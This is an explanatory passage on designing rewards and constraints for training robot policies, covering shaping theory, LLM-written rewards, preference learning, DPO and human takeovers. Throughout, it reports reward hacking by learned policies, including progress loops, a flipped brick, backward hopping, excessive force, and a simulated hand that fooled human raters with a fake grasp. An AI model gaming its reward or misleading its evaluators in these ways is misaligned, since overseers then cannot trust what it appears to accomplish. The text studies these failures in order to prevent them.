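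They tested the tradeoff itself on a drawer-opening task. As the request moved from "rapidly" through "balanced" to "precisely", the policy gave up efficiency for smoothness. At either extreme, it came close to the performance of a specialist trained for that objective alone. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one task and two objectives.

The word "safety" is also misleading, because the reward contains no penalty for collisions. An arm can sweep a mug off the counter in one smooth, energy-efficient movement. A user who says "carefully" probably wants the robot to avoid hitting the mug, but MO-VLA would respond by moving more smoothly. The weights are also hard to interpret. Smoothness and efficiency have different units, so a weight of 0.7 doesn't mean the robot prioritizes safety 70 percent of the time, or that it will stay below any particular level of risk.

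### When the cost is wrong

Setting limits requires a cost function, which someone can get wrong just as easily as the reward. Under SafeVLA's cost definitions as written, for example, a robot that knocks over a single sturdy vase in plain view in the middle of a large room may incur no cost. The room isn't confined, the vase isn't hidden, unstable or on the list of dangerous objects, and one vase isn't a dense group.

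Adding hazards together can also hide problems. SafeVLA's formal problem has a separate limit for each hazard, but its training procedure adds all five into one total with one multiplier. In a breakdown by hazard, corners and blind spots made up 96 percent of FLaRe's violations, so the total mostly measures bumping into things. SafeVLA reduced the total from 12.0 to 1.8, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per rollout, even though the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all five hazards. These numbers are small, perhaps a dozen events, and SafeVLA still did better than the imitation policy's 0.218. But nothing in the training would have prevented a real increase, because a robot could offset touching the stove more often by bumping into fewer doors. A separate limit on dangerous equipment would prevent that tradeoff.

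Yes-or-no costs also ignore severity. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that with a 200-newton limit on contact force, such a cost treats an impact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500. A robot that can't stay under the limit then has no reason to hit more softly. Graded costs are a natural remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. When Tayal and Nambi replaced their graded cost with a simple collision signal, violation-free success fell from 54 to 31 percent on one navigation task but rose from 49 to 60 percent on fetching.

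Limits are easier to choose and check than weights, although both can be wrong. Roy and colleagues tested whether limits are easier to choose by training a character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time and avoiding lava 99 percent of the time. They tried 49 combinations of penalty weights, and only two produced a character that met both requirements and performed well. After they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of 343 combinations worked. A better search would probably have found some, but the designer would still have been searching for numbers with no obvious meaning, whereas limits can be set directly to 90 and 99 percent.

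A policy can satisfy every limit and still fail at its task. A robot can avoid every collision, for example, by standing still. When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once, the character satisfied them all but stopped reaching its goal. They fixed this by also requiring a success rate of at least 99 percent. For the drawer, a designer might require a success rate of at least 80 percent and a collision rate of at most 5 percent.

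The effect of a weight can change during training. Some training methods compare a group of rollouts and divide each score by how much that score varies within the group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if the reward and costs are added together before this division, changing one multiplier also disturbs the influence of the others. They recommend dividing each score separately and then adding, which made training more stable. But the penalty for a collision then depends on how rare collisions are. With a nominal weight of 1, a collision would count as much as 0.67 successes among policy A's rollouts and 2.55 among policy B's, whereas a 5 percent limit on collisions means the same for both policies.

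Outsiders can also check a limit on collisions by counting them, but they can't tell from watching a robot whether its collision weight was 0.7. If 59 rollouts in a row have no collisions, they can be 95 percent confident that the true collision rate is below 5 percent. To be equally confident that it is below 1 percent, they need 299 in a row.

Fan and colleagues published a set of limits that a robot violates if, for example, it moves an object it wasn't asked to touch by more than 5 millimetres, or tilts what it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. They took the thresholds from safety standards, hardware limits and similar references rather than from the policies under test, and they drop a rule when the task requires breaking it, such as tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack. Fifteen policies that succeeded in more than 90 percent of tabletop tasks still broke at least one rule in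 18 to 28 percent of rollouts. Someone who finds 5 millimetres too strict can change it and recalculate, which makes arguing about these limits much more productive than arguing about whether a weight should be 0.7 or 0.8.

### Whose wishes count

When a robot hits someone, that person is often not the one who gave the instruction. In MO-VLA, whoever speaks to the robot sets the weights. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) likewise turns a person's spoken or written feedback into weights. In SafeVLA, the researchers chose the limit. None of these methods includes a procedure for weighing the wishes of a user who wants speed, a bystander who wants distance and an operator who wants more drawers opened per hour.

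It would be sensible to protect bystanders with limits that users can't change, and let users adjust the weights within those limits. Telling the robot to work "quickly" could then make it faster only as long as it stayed under the collision limit. The operator, who is usually responsible for injuries, could set the limits, ideally after asking the people who will be standing nearby.

The limits should also apply to each group of people separately. Suppose a robot divides its time equally between an office, where it never hits anyone, and a nursery, where it hits a child in 10 percent of rollouts. It meets an average limit of 5 percent, even though all of the collisions are with children.

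## Write the reward as code and add intermediate rewards

To train a robot on criteria and limits like these, a designer has to turn them into a number that a computer can calculate at every step. The most direct way is to write a short program. For the drawer task, the program might return 1 when the middle drawer is at least 15 centimetres open and the other two are shut, and 0 otherwise.

A coded reward needs measurements. A simulator supplies the exact position of every object, so coded rewards are standard there. On a real robot, somebody has to fit a sensor to the drawer or use a model that estimates progress from video. Some coded rewards don't measure the outcome. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Liu, Li and colleagues score a VLA's proposed movements by how closely they match a demonstration. The robot doesn't have to move during training, but as in imitation learning, the score doesn't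 depend on whether the drawer opens.

### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, find a spoon, grasp it and lift it out, and succeeds at each stage 30 percent of the time. It completes the whole task in 0.8 percent of rollouts, or about 5 out of 600. A reward for success alone gives the other 595 the same score, whether the robot had the spoon in its gripper or never touched the drawer. Adding a reward for opening the drawer would give the roughly 180 rollouts in which it opened a higher score than the rest.

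With so few successes, the model that estimates advantages also has little to learn from.

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the arm learned to lift a brick, and separately to stack a brick that was already in its hand. On the full task, which combines the two, it learned nothing. They then added rewards for getting partway:

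| What the simulator detects | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With a reward for lifting a brick, the robot arm learned to lift it, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still didn't stack the brick on a second one. It learned the full task only after the designers added reward terms that increased smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

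In the same experiments, Popov and colleagues found a way to avoid much of this work. They started practice episodes at random points along a successful attempt, so the arm sometimes began with the brick almost in place. The success reward alone was then enough, and every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps. A team fine-tuning a real robot can do something similar by placing the gripper at the handle before some rollouts.

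An imitation-trained policy that already succeeds in a third of its attempts may need no intermediate rewards. The T-shirt folding in π*0.6 used none beyond the penalty of −1 per step.

### Two rewards that overpay for progress

Progress can be expressed as a number from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of the required 15 centimetres that the drawer has opened. Two obvious ways of rewarding it cause problems.

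The first reward function rewards every gain in progress but doesn't penalize losses. A robot that opens the drawer from 0.2 to 0.6 receives 0.4. It can then push the drawer back to 0.2 without penalty and open it again for another 0.4. Three of these loops give 1.2, which is more than the 1 it receives for opening the drawer fully in one go. Adding a success bonus doesn't help, because the robot can loop until just before the deadline and then collect the bonus as well.

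In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a simulated rider earned a reward for driving towards the goal and received no penalty for driving away. The rider drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

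Signed differences fix this because a loss subtracts as much reward as the matching gain added. The loop then gives a total reward of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. A penalty for each step can also work, but the designer has to know how quickly the robot can loop. If a loop takes 20 steps, the penalty must exceed 0.4 / 20 = 0.02 per step.

The second faulty reward equals the current level of progress at every step, and the rollout ends when the robot succeeds. A robot that waits at 0.9 progress for 50 steps gets a total reward of 45, while one that finishes at once gets 1. The table compares some fixes for a robot that starts at 0.9.

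| Reward per step | Finish at once | Wait 50 steps, then finish |
|---|---|---|
| Progress level | 1 | 46 |
| Progress level − 0.5 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Progress level − 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Signed difference | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Signed difference − 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.41 |

A step penalty of 0.5 is too small, because the robot still gets a net reward of 0.4 for each step it waits. The penalty has to exceed the highest reward per step that the robot could get by waiting. Signed differences give no reward for waiting, so even a tiny step penalty then makes finishing at once the better choice.

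### Shaping terms that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each situation s, such as the progress level. When the robot moves from s to s', the new reward is:

r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally, as in the examples so far.

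To see why the added terms cancel, take γ = 1 and three steps:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each intermediate state's potential is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. They also cancel with discounting, and over T steps the added terms sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final potential is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot can't influence its starting point, so the added terms lower every policy's return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

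The result depends on several conditions:

- Φ depends only on the current situation, not on how the robot got there.
- The added terms use the same γ as the training.
- Every rollout ends with a potential of 0, whether it ends in success, failure or a timeout.
- If γ = 1, every rollout eventually ends.

The requirement that the final potential be 0 is easy to miss, and ignoring it can change which action is best. Suppose a robot has brought a charger 90 percent of the way to a socket. A final push succeeds 40 percent of the time and otherwise knocks the charger away, which returns progress to 0 with no time to recover. Success gives a reward of 1, so under the original reward pushing averages 0.4 and waiting gives 0. If progress is used as the potential and isn't reset at the deadline, waiting gives 0.9. A successful push gives 2, 1 for success and 1 for progress, but a failed push gives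 0. Pushing therefore averages 0.8, and the robot waits. Setting the final potential to 0 removes the 0.9 at the deadline and makes pushing the better choice again.

Leaving out γ causes a related problem. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Robo-Dopamine* that with discounting, using the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the reward is equivalent, apart from a constant, to giving a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s) in each later state. This is a small version of the waiting reward, and it can make staying in a safe position worth more than attempting a risky last movement. On three real-robot tasks, replacing the cancelling terms with the plain difference cut average success from 85.0 to 41.3 percent, and the robot tended to stall in states that were "good enough". The missing γ may not explain the whole drop, because the full reward also includes a separate reward for success, which the plain difference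 lacks.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe for every task. A designer who knows more about a particular task can sometimes use another form safely, but has to check that it is safe for that task.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the original reward was right. If r wrongly counts opening the top drawer as a success, shaping will help the robot open the top drawer sooner. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the theory also doesn't supply the potential Φ. A poor choice of Φ can slow training, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

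A good potential approximates the value of each situation. In the earlier drawer example, the value was −50 in front of the handle and −21 after a square grip, and the step's own reward was −1. If those values are the potentials, the shaped reward for the grip is −1 − 21 + 50 = +28, which is exactly its advantage. The robot learns that the grip was good before it sees whether the drawer opens. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates. A good potential therefore gives the robot better initial estimates, which it can still correct through practice.

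### Mistakes in published reward code

The Lego rewards went wrong in three ways during development. In one version, the program measured the brick's height at the wrong point, so the arm earned the lifting reward by flipping the brick over. In another, the arm learned a grip that worked for lifting but not for stacking. In the third, the arm did not stack the bricks, because it would lose the holding reward before it started receiving the stacking reward.

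The flipped brick is a simple bug that watching a few videos would reveal. The other two failures are harder to foresee because each reward term looks sensible by itself. A larger reward for stacking might not have fixed the failure to stack, since an arm that never completes the unrewarded steps never receives that reward.

Widely used benchmarks contain mistakes too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, examined the rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots. The researchers wrote one policy that hops while facing backwards and another that rocks in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of trained policies on the walking and crawling tasks. Few people would consider hopping backwards the intended way to walk. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the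 available reward, and the two researchers who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural, though two raters is a small number.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers find such mistakes by training a policy and watching it, then adjust the weights. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked research groups how they had designed their rewards. All eight that replied had written a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms until the learned policy looked satisfactory.

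In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) showed through computational experiments that a reward can overfit to the learning algorithm and settings used to tune it, so that it works worse with others. They then observed experts designing rewards and found the same problem. A robotics team that changes its training algorithm therefore has reason to test the reward again, even if the task and the reward code are the same.

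The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in a given situation by itself, whereas training maximises the total reward. In the waiting example, a reward of 0.9 for being nearly finished and 1 for being finished looks reasonable at each step, and the mistake appears only when someone adds up the rewards for 50 steps of waiting.

Trial and error also covers only the situations the designer tries. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and act cautiously in new ones. A reward tuned on an empty counter would then be weak evidence of how the designer wants the robot to behave around a mug.

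### Rewards written by language models

Language models can automate much of this tuning. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and asked it to write a batch of reward programs. It trained a policy with each program and kept the program whose policy scored best on the task. GPT-4 then used statistics on how each term of that reward had changed during training to write the next batch. The resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated tasks and on 15 out of 20 in another.

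Testing several reward programs matters because their quality varies widely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a Eureka run in which a model wrote eight of them for a button-pressing task. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

Eureka chooses rewards by task score, so it can't tell a robot that pushes a package to its destination from one that throws it there. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, added a model that watches the robot. Their system, RDA, repeats this loop five times:

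1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward programs, each a weighted sum with one term per subtask.
2. A computer trains a policy with each program and records videos of the results.
3. GPT-5 watches the videos, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong.
4. The system keeps the program with the highest average score.
5. GPT-5 revises the subtasks and the code to fix the problems it found.

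In one test, the instruction told a humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. Under an early policy, the robot leaned its torso against the box. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and found that the forward-motion reward was outweighing the contact reward. It then multiplied the forward-motion reward by the lower of the two hands' contact values. With this change, the robot earns nothing for pushing unless both hands are on the box, whereas adding the rewards would let it make up for poor contact by pushing faster.

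Lee and colleagues tested RDA in simulation on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and 4 tasks from HumanoidBench. They compared it with Eureka, using the same language model and computing budget, and with the benchmarks' own rewards. In the table, the "human, dense" reward includes intermediate terms, and the "human, sparse" reward is given only for success. Alignment is GPT-4.1's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the policy follows the instruction, based on videos of the policy.

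| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Human, sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(The paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the dense human rewards on HumanoidBench, but the chart shows the lower numbers above.)

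On the tabletop tasks, RDA was only slightly better than Eureka. On the humanoid tasks, it followed instructions better but completed fewer tasks. The humanoid comparison is somewhat unfair to the human-written rewards. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, and the people who designed the original rewards didn't have to account for conditions such as "maintain contact". RDA also uses one vision-language model to select rewards by judging videos, and another to grade the results, so the two may make the same mistakes.

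Video analysis seems to matter most. On two representative tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka that reused its best policy raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success to 1.00 but barely changed alignment.

RDA can still produce rewards that conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball repeatedly discouraged the humanoid from throwing it, much as the reward for holding a brick discouraged Popov's arm from stacking it.

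When *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such methods with matched training budgets, RDA's results were inconsistent on humanoid tasks and on Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks. The researchers suggest that a video model can't easily judge these tasks. One policy trained on a generated reward scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The force doesn't show on video, so a reward for this task needs an explicit force term or limit.

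The search also requires training many policies, 40 per task for most methods in that comparison. If each policy needed 1,200 rollouts, as in the collar experiment, a real robot would have to make 48,000 attempts per task, so this kind of search mostly makes sense in simulation.

### A combined reward on a real robot

Su, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *IG-RFT*, found a cheaper way to add intermediate rewards on a physical two-armed robot. They fine-tuned a VLA on four long jobs: packing a parcel, bagging fruit, stacking blocks and shelving drinks. Their reward has two parts:

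- The trajectory reward pays 1/T at each of the T steps of a successful rollout, and 0 if it fails.
- The subtask reward pays Φ(t/T) − Φ((t − 1)/T) at step t, where Φ rises smoothly around the moment when the robot completes each subtask.

The final reward is a weighted average of the trajectory reward and the subtask reward. Suppose the two have equal weight, a successful parcel rollout lasts 300 steps, and closing the flaps accounts for half of the subtask reward. Closing the flaps then adds 0.25 to the final reward over a few steps, while the trajectory reward adds about 0.0017 per step.

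The program needs only the length of the episode and the time at which each subtask ended, not the position of the parcel. A vision-language model supplies the subtask labels for the demonstrations. The drawback is that Φ depends on elapsed time rather than on what has happened to the parcel. Because elapsed time only increases, the subtask reward never penalizes the robot for dropping the parcel and picking it up again. The formula looks like Ng and colleagues' shaping, but their guarantee doesn't directly apply because t/T can't be computed until the rollout is over.

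The full system succeeded in 85.0 percent of trials, compared with 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning and 40.0 percent for standard offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recordings. The reward accounts for only part of that gain, because the full system also reduces random variation in the robot's movements when it handles objects and adds a final stage in which people correct the robot as it practises. Before that stage, it succeeded in 40.0 percent of trials, the same as the standard method without the new reward.

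Su and colleagues measured the reward's contribution by removing one component at a time on the two hardest tasks, parcels and drinks:

| Version | Average success | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.5% | – |
| Without the subtask reward | 50.0% | 27.5 |
| Without the adjustment to random variation | 62.5% | 15 |
| Without the trajectory reward | 67.5% | 10 |

These drops can't be added, because the components may overlap. Each average comes from 40 trials, so removing the subtask reward led to 11 fewer successes, which is unlikely to be chance, while removing the trajectory reward led to 4 fewer, which easily could be. Without the subtask reward, the robot also completed an average of 61 percent of the subtasks in each attempt, compared with 92 percent for the full system.

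## Use human comparisons and corrections

People can recognise some of the behaviour they want from a robot more easily than they can define it. Most people could watch two videos of a robot opening a drawer and pick the gentler one, but few could write a formula for "gentle" based on joint positions. People can also take over the controls when the robot is about to make a mistake and show it what to do instead. Comparisons and corrections both let people influence training without writing a reward, although somebody still has to decide how training uses them.

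### Turning comparisons into scores

Suppose ten people compare a gentle opening with a yank, and eight prefer the gentle one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns choices like these into scores. It gives each rollout a score r and assumes that

P(gentle preferred) = exp(r_gentle) / (exp(r_gentle) + exp(r_yank))

The best-fitting scores differ by ln(8/2), or about 1.39. For example, scores of 1.39 and 0 give 4 / (4 + 1) = 80 percent. Scores of 11.39 and 10 fit equally well, because only the difference matters.

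The gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Everyone may prefer a centred collar to a slightly crooked one and an intact mug to a smashed one, but those answers don't show that the mug matters more. To show that, people would have to choose between a crooked collar with an intact mug and a centred collar with a smashed mug.

### Training on a learned reward

A designer can fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the policy on its scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this for simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one, called it a tie or said they couldn't tell. A neural network predicted a reward for each step and was trained so that the clips people preferred tended to have higher total rewards. Meanwhile,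 a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the predicted rewards, and the next clips came from the policy's new attempts. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so the model never predicted a choice with more than 95 percent confidence.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the benchmarks' own rewards. Robometer, a more recent reward model for robots, also learns from comparisons between rollouts.

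The comparisons have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the reward model learned just part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

Someone also still has to write the criteria for comparing clips, which means designing a reward in ordinary language. The instructions for a one-legged robot told raters to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. The instructions for a four-legged robot put standing upright first, which helped the human comparisons train this robot better than artificial ones calculated from the benchmark's reward.

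Designers can also use comparisons for only the part of a reward that is hard to code. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, kept the coded task rewards for simulated robot hands and asked people only which of two videos looked more human-like. They trained a reward model on the answers and added its score to the task reward. The model took finger positions and commands as input, but not the objects, so one model could serve many tasks. After four rounds, the probability that people preferred the new behaviour to the original had risen by 22.3 percent.

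### The hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated hand trying to grasp an object. The policy learned to hold the hand in front of the object, in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp on video even though the hand held nothing. This fooled the raters, and their choices reinforced the behavior. To address this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

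The raters rewarded fake grasps because they looked the same as real ones from that angle, not because the raters were careless. More raters watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake.

Christiano and colleagues also ran into this limit with the penalties for large joint forces in the benchmarks' own rewards, which they removed because raters can't see such forces. They also told raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This instruction makes answers more consistent, but a rater who follows it can't object to a mug that breaks off-screen or a second after the clip ends.

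It therefore helps to list what people care about before collecting comparisons, and to check that each item is visible in the clips. A second camera angle would have exposed the fake grasp, and longer clips can show later consequences, but measuring contact forces still requires a sensor.

### Updating the policy directly

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of raising the average reward while a KL penalty, with weight β, holds the policy close to the reference policy. For the policy that best achieves this goal, the reward of a rollout ζ must equal

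r(ζ) = β × log(π(ζ) / π_ref(ζ)) + constant

Here π(ζ) is the probability that the policy produces the movements in the rollout, and π_ref(ζ) is the same probability under the reference policy. A rollout with a high reward is one that the best policy makes much more likely than before. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula removes the constant, provided both rollouts have the same instruction and starting situation. The loss for one comparison is then

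L = −log σ(β × [log(π(ζ_w) / π_ref(ζ_w)) − log(π(ζ_l) / π_ref(ζ_l))])

- **ζ_w and ζ_l** are the preferred and rejected rollouts.
- **Each log ratio** measures how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to produce that rollout. It is the sum of the log ratios for the individual movements.
- **β** determines how far the policy has to move to fit the comparisons. A larger β means a smaller move.
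- **σ(x)** is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns the difference into a predicted probability that people prefer ζ_w.
- **−log** makes the loss small when that probability is high.

Before training, both ratios are 1, the predicted probability is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the gentle opening twice as likely and the yank half as likely. With β at 1, the predicted probability rises to 80 percent, which matches the eight raters out of ten, and the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 0.1, the same change raises the predicted probability to only 53 percent. To reach 80 percent with β still at 0.1, the gentle opening would have to become about a million times more likely relative to the yank. Over 100 steps, that amounts to only about 15 percent per step.

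The DPO loss doesn't identify which movement made one rollout better than the other. It favours everything in the preferred rollout, including any fumbles, and discourages everything in the rejected one, including a good grip. Many comparisons can average out these errors, but a handful may not. DPO has the advantage of leaving no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but the designer needs new comparisons when the policy starts behaving differently.

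### Comparisons generated from designed costs

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied trajectory-level DPO to OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters. People didn't compare the rollouts. The system ranked them as follows:

1. A vision-language model splits the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it.
2. Vision models locate key points, such as the centres of the grape and the bowl.
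3. GPT-4o writes a cost function for each stage, aimed at task completion, safety or efficiency. A safety cost might penalise coming too close to an obstacle, and an efficiency cost might count the steps needed to cover the remaining distance.
4. The policy attempts each task five times. Each rollout gets a score that combines its costs, whether it succeeded and how likely the policy was to produce it.
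5. DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts for each task.

Average success was 50.3 percent across 300 real-robot trials on 30 tasks, compared with 32.3 percent for supervised fine-tuning and 39.3 percent for DPO applied to individual steps. The real-robot preference data contained 30 rollouts, selected from 75.

In a separate test, the researchers changed the costs to favour different objectives:

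| Training | Real: collisions | Real: steps | Real: success | Simulated: collisions | Simulated: steps | Simulated: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% | 66.5% | 73 | 27.5% |
| Safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% | 46.0% | 74 | 37.0% |
| Efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% | 57.5% | 65 | 38.5% |
| Task completion | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% | 59.5% | 70 | 42.5% |

Averaged over the real and simulated tests, the safety version reduced collisions by 37 percent relative to supervised fine-tuning, and the efficiency version shortened rollouts by 11 percent, so the costs seem to steer the policy. But on the real robot, training for task completion alone achieved more than 60 percent of the safety version's reduction in collisions, perhaps because a more competent robot bumps into fewer things. The safety version still collided in about 30 percent of real rollouts, and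 the efficiency version collided more often than the original policy.

Any mistakes a person or GPT-4o makes in designing the costs carry over into these preferences. In one published example, the cost described as ensuring that the grape rests in the bowl measures only the distance from the gripper to the bowl, so an empty gripper hovering over the bowl would get a perfect score for that stage. The separate success check limits the damage, but if all five attempts fail, a rollout could still be preferred partly because its empty gripper was close to the bowl.

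Zhang and colleagues multiply exp(−cost) across the stages, so that poor early stages count against the whole rollout. However, this product equals exp(−total cost), so it ranks rollouts in the same order as adding the costs. The published weights are 0.01 for this term and 2 for success. If costs are never negative, as in the examples, the designed costs can contribute at most 0.01 points and could do little more than break ties. Yet removing them lowered simulated success from 43.1 to 36.8 percent, so the code may scale them differently from the formula.

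GRAPE's success rates are now mainly of historical interest. On the LIBERO benchmark, GRAPE improved OpenVLA's success by about 7 percent. In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) later used reinforcement learning to train one model that succeeded in 98 percent of attempts across 130 simulated LIBERO tasks.

### When some of the answers are wrong

People misclick, get tired and disagree with each other. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, tested how well training works despite such errors. They fine-tuned diffusion policies, which produce each movement by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They calculated the DPO loss by summing the log ratios over these denoising steps.

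Under ordinary DPO, an answer that reverses a person's real preference can do lasting damage, because the loss on that answer keeps growing as the policy gets better at what people wanted. RoDiF scores each comparison between 0 and 1 at each step, which limits how much any one comparison can change the total. The designer also estimates γ, the fraction of answers that may be wrong. Once the total score approaches 1 − γ of its maximum, satisfying the remaining comparisons improves the training objective much less.

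The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks. They chose a preferred behaviour for each, such as passing obstacles on the left, and paired every rollout that showed it with every rollout that didn't. They also reversed some of the labels at random. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that showed the preferred behaviour after training.

| Task | Before | No errors | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
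|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 20 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Push blocks | 20 | 68 | 75 | 66 |
| Sort blocks | 23 | 38 | 34 | 33 |
| Align a box | 82 | 90 | 89 | 86 |
| Stack blocks | 26 | 52 | 43 | 41 |

Ordinary DPO performed about as well as RoDiF when the labels had no errors, but deteriorated more as errors increased. However, RoDiF's gains on sorting were small even with perfect labels. The box-aligning policy usually pushed from the preferred side but completed its task in no more than 12 percent of attempts.

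Random reversals are also a fairly easy test, because each rollout appears in many comparisons and most of its labels remain correct even when 30 percent are wrong. But if most raters had believed the grasping hand's fake grasp, a method that discounts the minority could have discarded the few correct answers.

RoDiF also needs a reasonable value of γ. In a test with a 20 percent error rate, it worked best when γ matched or slightly exceeded that rate. A team could estimate the rate by showing people some pairs twice. If errors are random and independent, a 20 percent error rate should lead to different answers 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). This check won't reveal mistakes that people make consistently.

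### Taking over the controls

Corrections suit tasks that a person can do but a robot can't yet do reliably. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains a small policy on a real robot. Training starts with 20–30 demonstrations and a classifier that judges success from camera images. While the robot practises, an operator watches and can take over at any time with a 3D mouse.

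HIL-SERL stores the operator's movements with both the demonstrations and the practice data, but stores the policy's own movements only with the practice data. Each training batch draws equally from the two sets, so human movements get extra weight. The policy can still abandon an operator's correction if it finds something better, because HIL-SERL estimates how much reward each movement leads to. By contrast, Amin and colleagues' method for π*0.6 treats every correction as a good action.

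HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, including inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt, and in all 10 trials of assembling a whole IKEA shelf. Training took 1–2.5 hours for most tasks and 6 hours for the timing belt. The imitation baselines averaged 49.7 percent success. For most tasks, the baseline was HG-DAgger, which copies human corrections instead of learning from rewards. It had the same number of practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of human takeovers. For two fast-moving tasks, where taking over is difficult, the baseline simply imitated 50 or 200 demonstrations.

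An operator's corrections made a large difference on some tasks, but not every task needed them. When trained with 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the reinforcement learning policy succeeded in 48 percent of memory insertions and never assembled a car dashboard, but it flipped an object in a pan every time.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ConRFT*, applied a similar approach to Octo, a small pretrained VLA. After initial training on 20–30 demonstrations, the robot practised with human takeovers. During practice, ConRFT combines estimated reward with some direct copying, and gradually reduces the weight on copying. The researchers compared average success on eight real tasks, with 20 trials per task:

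| Method | Human takeovers | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, before practice | No | 39.4% |
| HIL-SERL, starting from scratch | Yes | 31.9% |
| HG-DAgger | Yes | 65.0% |
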